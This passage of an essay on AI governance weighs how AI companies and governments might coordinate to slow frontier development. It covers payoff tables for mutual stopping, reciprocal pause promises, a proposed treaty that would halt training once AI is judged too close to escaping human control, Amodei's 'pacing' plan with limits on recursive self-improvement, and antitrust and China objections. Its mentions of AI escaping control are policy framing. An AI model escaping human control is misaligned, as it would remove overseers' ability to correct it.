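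A promise to stop if the rival does would protect these managers from the loss of 200. Reciprocity removes the fear of losing to a rival, but it can't make managers value the safeguards enough to stop. Managers who value them at 40 score −60 when both companies stop and −1,160 when theirs stops alone, so they prefer to continue whether or not the rival stops.

The table also assumes that a company gains nothing by continuing while its rival waits. If it could score more than 900 that way, even the managers who value the safeguards at 1,000 would continue unless they faced an exit cost. If each company promises to stop only after the other has, both may keep going while they wait. They need a common date for stopping and someone to tell each that the other has stopped. Embedded evaluators could do this if the companies let them report quickly.

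Anthropic's revised policy contains a promise of this kind, to delay if every serious competitor has strong safeguards. Mowshowitz suggested a simpler one after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic would hold back new versions of its strongest models until about the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic was ahead, so he thought it was in a position to reciprocate.

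Both companies slowed down that autumn. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Each had its own reasons, so their restraint doesn't show that either was responding to the other. But OpenAI's complaint fits a company that might wait longer if it could see its rivals waiting too.

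### Extending the promise to governments

Governments, unlike companies, can bind a developer that refuses to join a commitment. In late 2024, campaigners proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would make an if-then commitment binding under international law. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once public AI safety institutes decided that AI was too close to escaping human control. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of its model was below a set level. The campaigners give the example of 0.002 percent a year, which they describe as the level people accept for nuclear reactors.

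In the calculation, the treaty would reduce the cost of stopping from 1,200 to 100 for companies in the countries that joined. It would also take the decision about the threshold away from developers. What developers might have to give up would be unusually clear, since any developer above the limit would have to stop, however much it lost by doing so. But nobody knows how to measure a one in 50,000 chance of losing control of an AI system, so the figure is much less exact in practice than it looks.

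The plan also depends on stopping just in time. One reader asked whether it meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The worry is fair because models would keep improving while governments took time to agree on the test results and check one another's data centres. Governments would have to set the threshold well below the point of danger, and optimists would then ask why they were stopping so early.

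Amodei's plan is less demanding. His September essay links its central phrase to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then wants their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Pacing means that companies take "adequate" time to make their models safe, with evaluators to confirm it. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". People with very different views of the danger can accept this definition, partly because it doesn't specify how much time is adequate. If people at rival companies sign a public letter, a company can be more confident that those rivals want to slow down, but the letter can't show that they have slowed down.

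In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their own successors. He accepts that the law should slow every company, but he still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who wants development to stop would find the slowdown he accepts far too small.

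### The case against coordination

Competitors that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Ball warns that companies could break antitrust law even by sharing safety information directly, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, a plan Mowshowitz welcomed. A smaller competitor might reasonably fear that three of the largest developers will write standards that only they can afford to meet. Some critics already accuse leading companies of slowing AI progress. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to a report of these accusations, under a headline about whether the companies' motive is safety or control of the market.

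Government supervision would reduce this danger, since officials could allow companies to agree on safeguards while forbidding them to agree on prices or customers. Some of the danger would remain, because officials rely on the largest companies for much of what they know.

Countries outside the agreement are another problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Restricting chips may give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely. It also makes it harder to persuade China to join a treaty, since its government would be accepting limits alongside countries openly trying to hold it back.

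Agreements may also slow releases without slowing research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release does little to prevent harm that a model could cause while still inside the company, one of the dangers that worried Amodei most after the Hugging Face break-in.

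Finally, delay can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, a coordinated delay would postpone such cures everywhere, while a delay by one company would leave its rivals free to pursue them. A mistaken standard would likewise lead every developer into the same error at once. Amodei answers that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He may be right, but someone who thinks that chance is already tiny has no reason to accept the delay, even if every rival accepts it.
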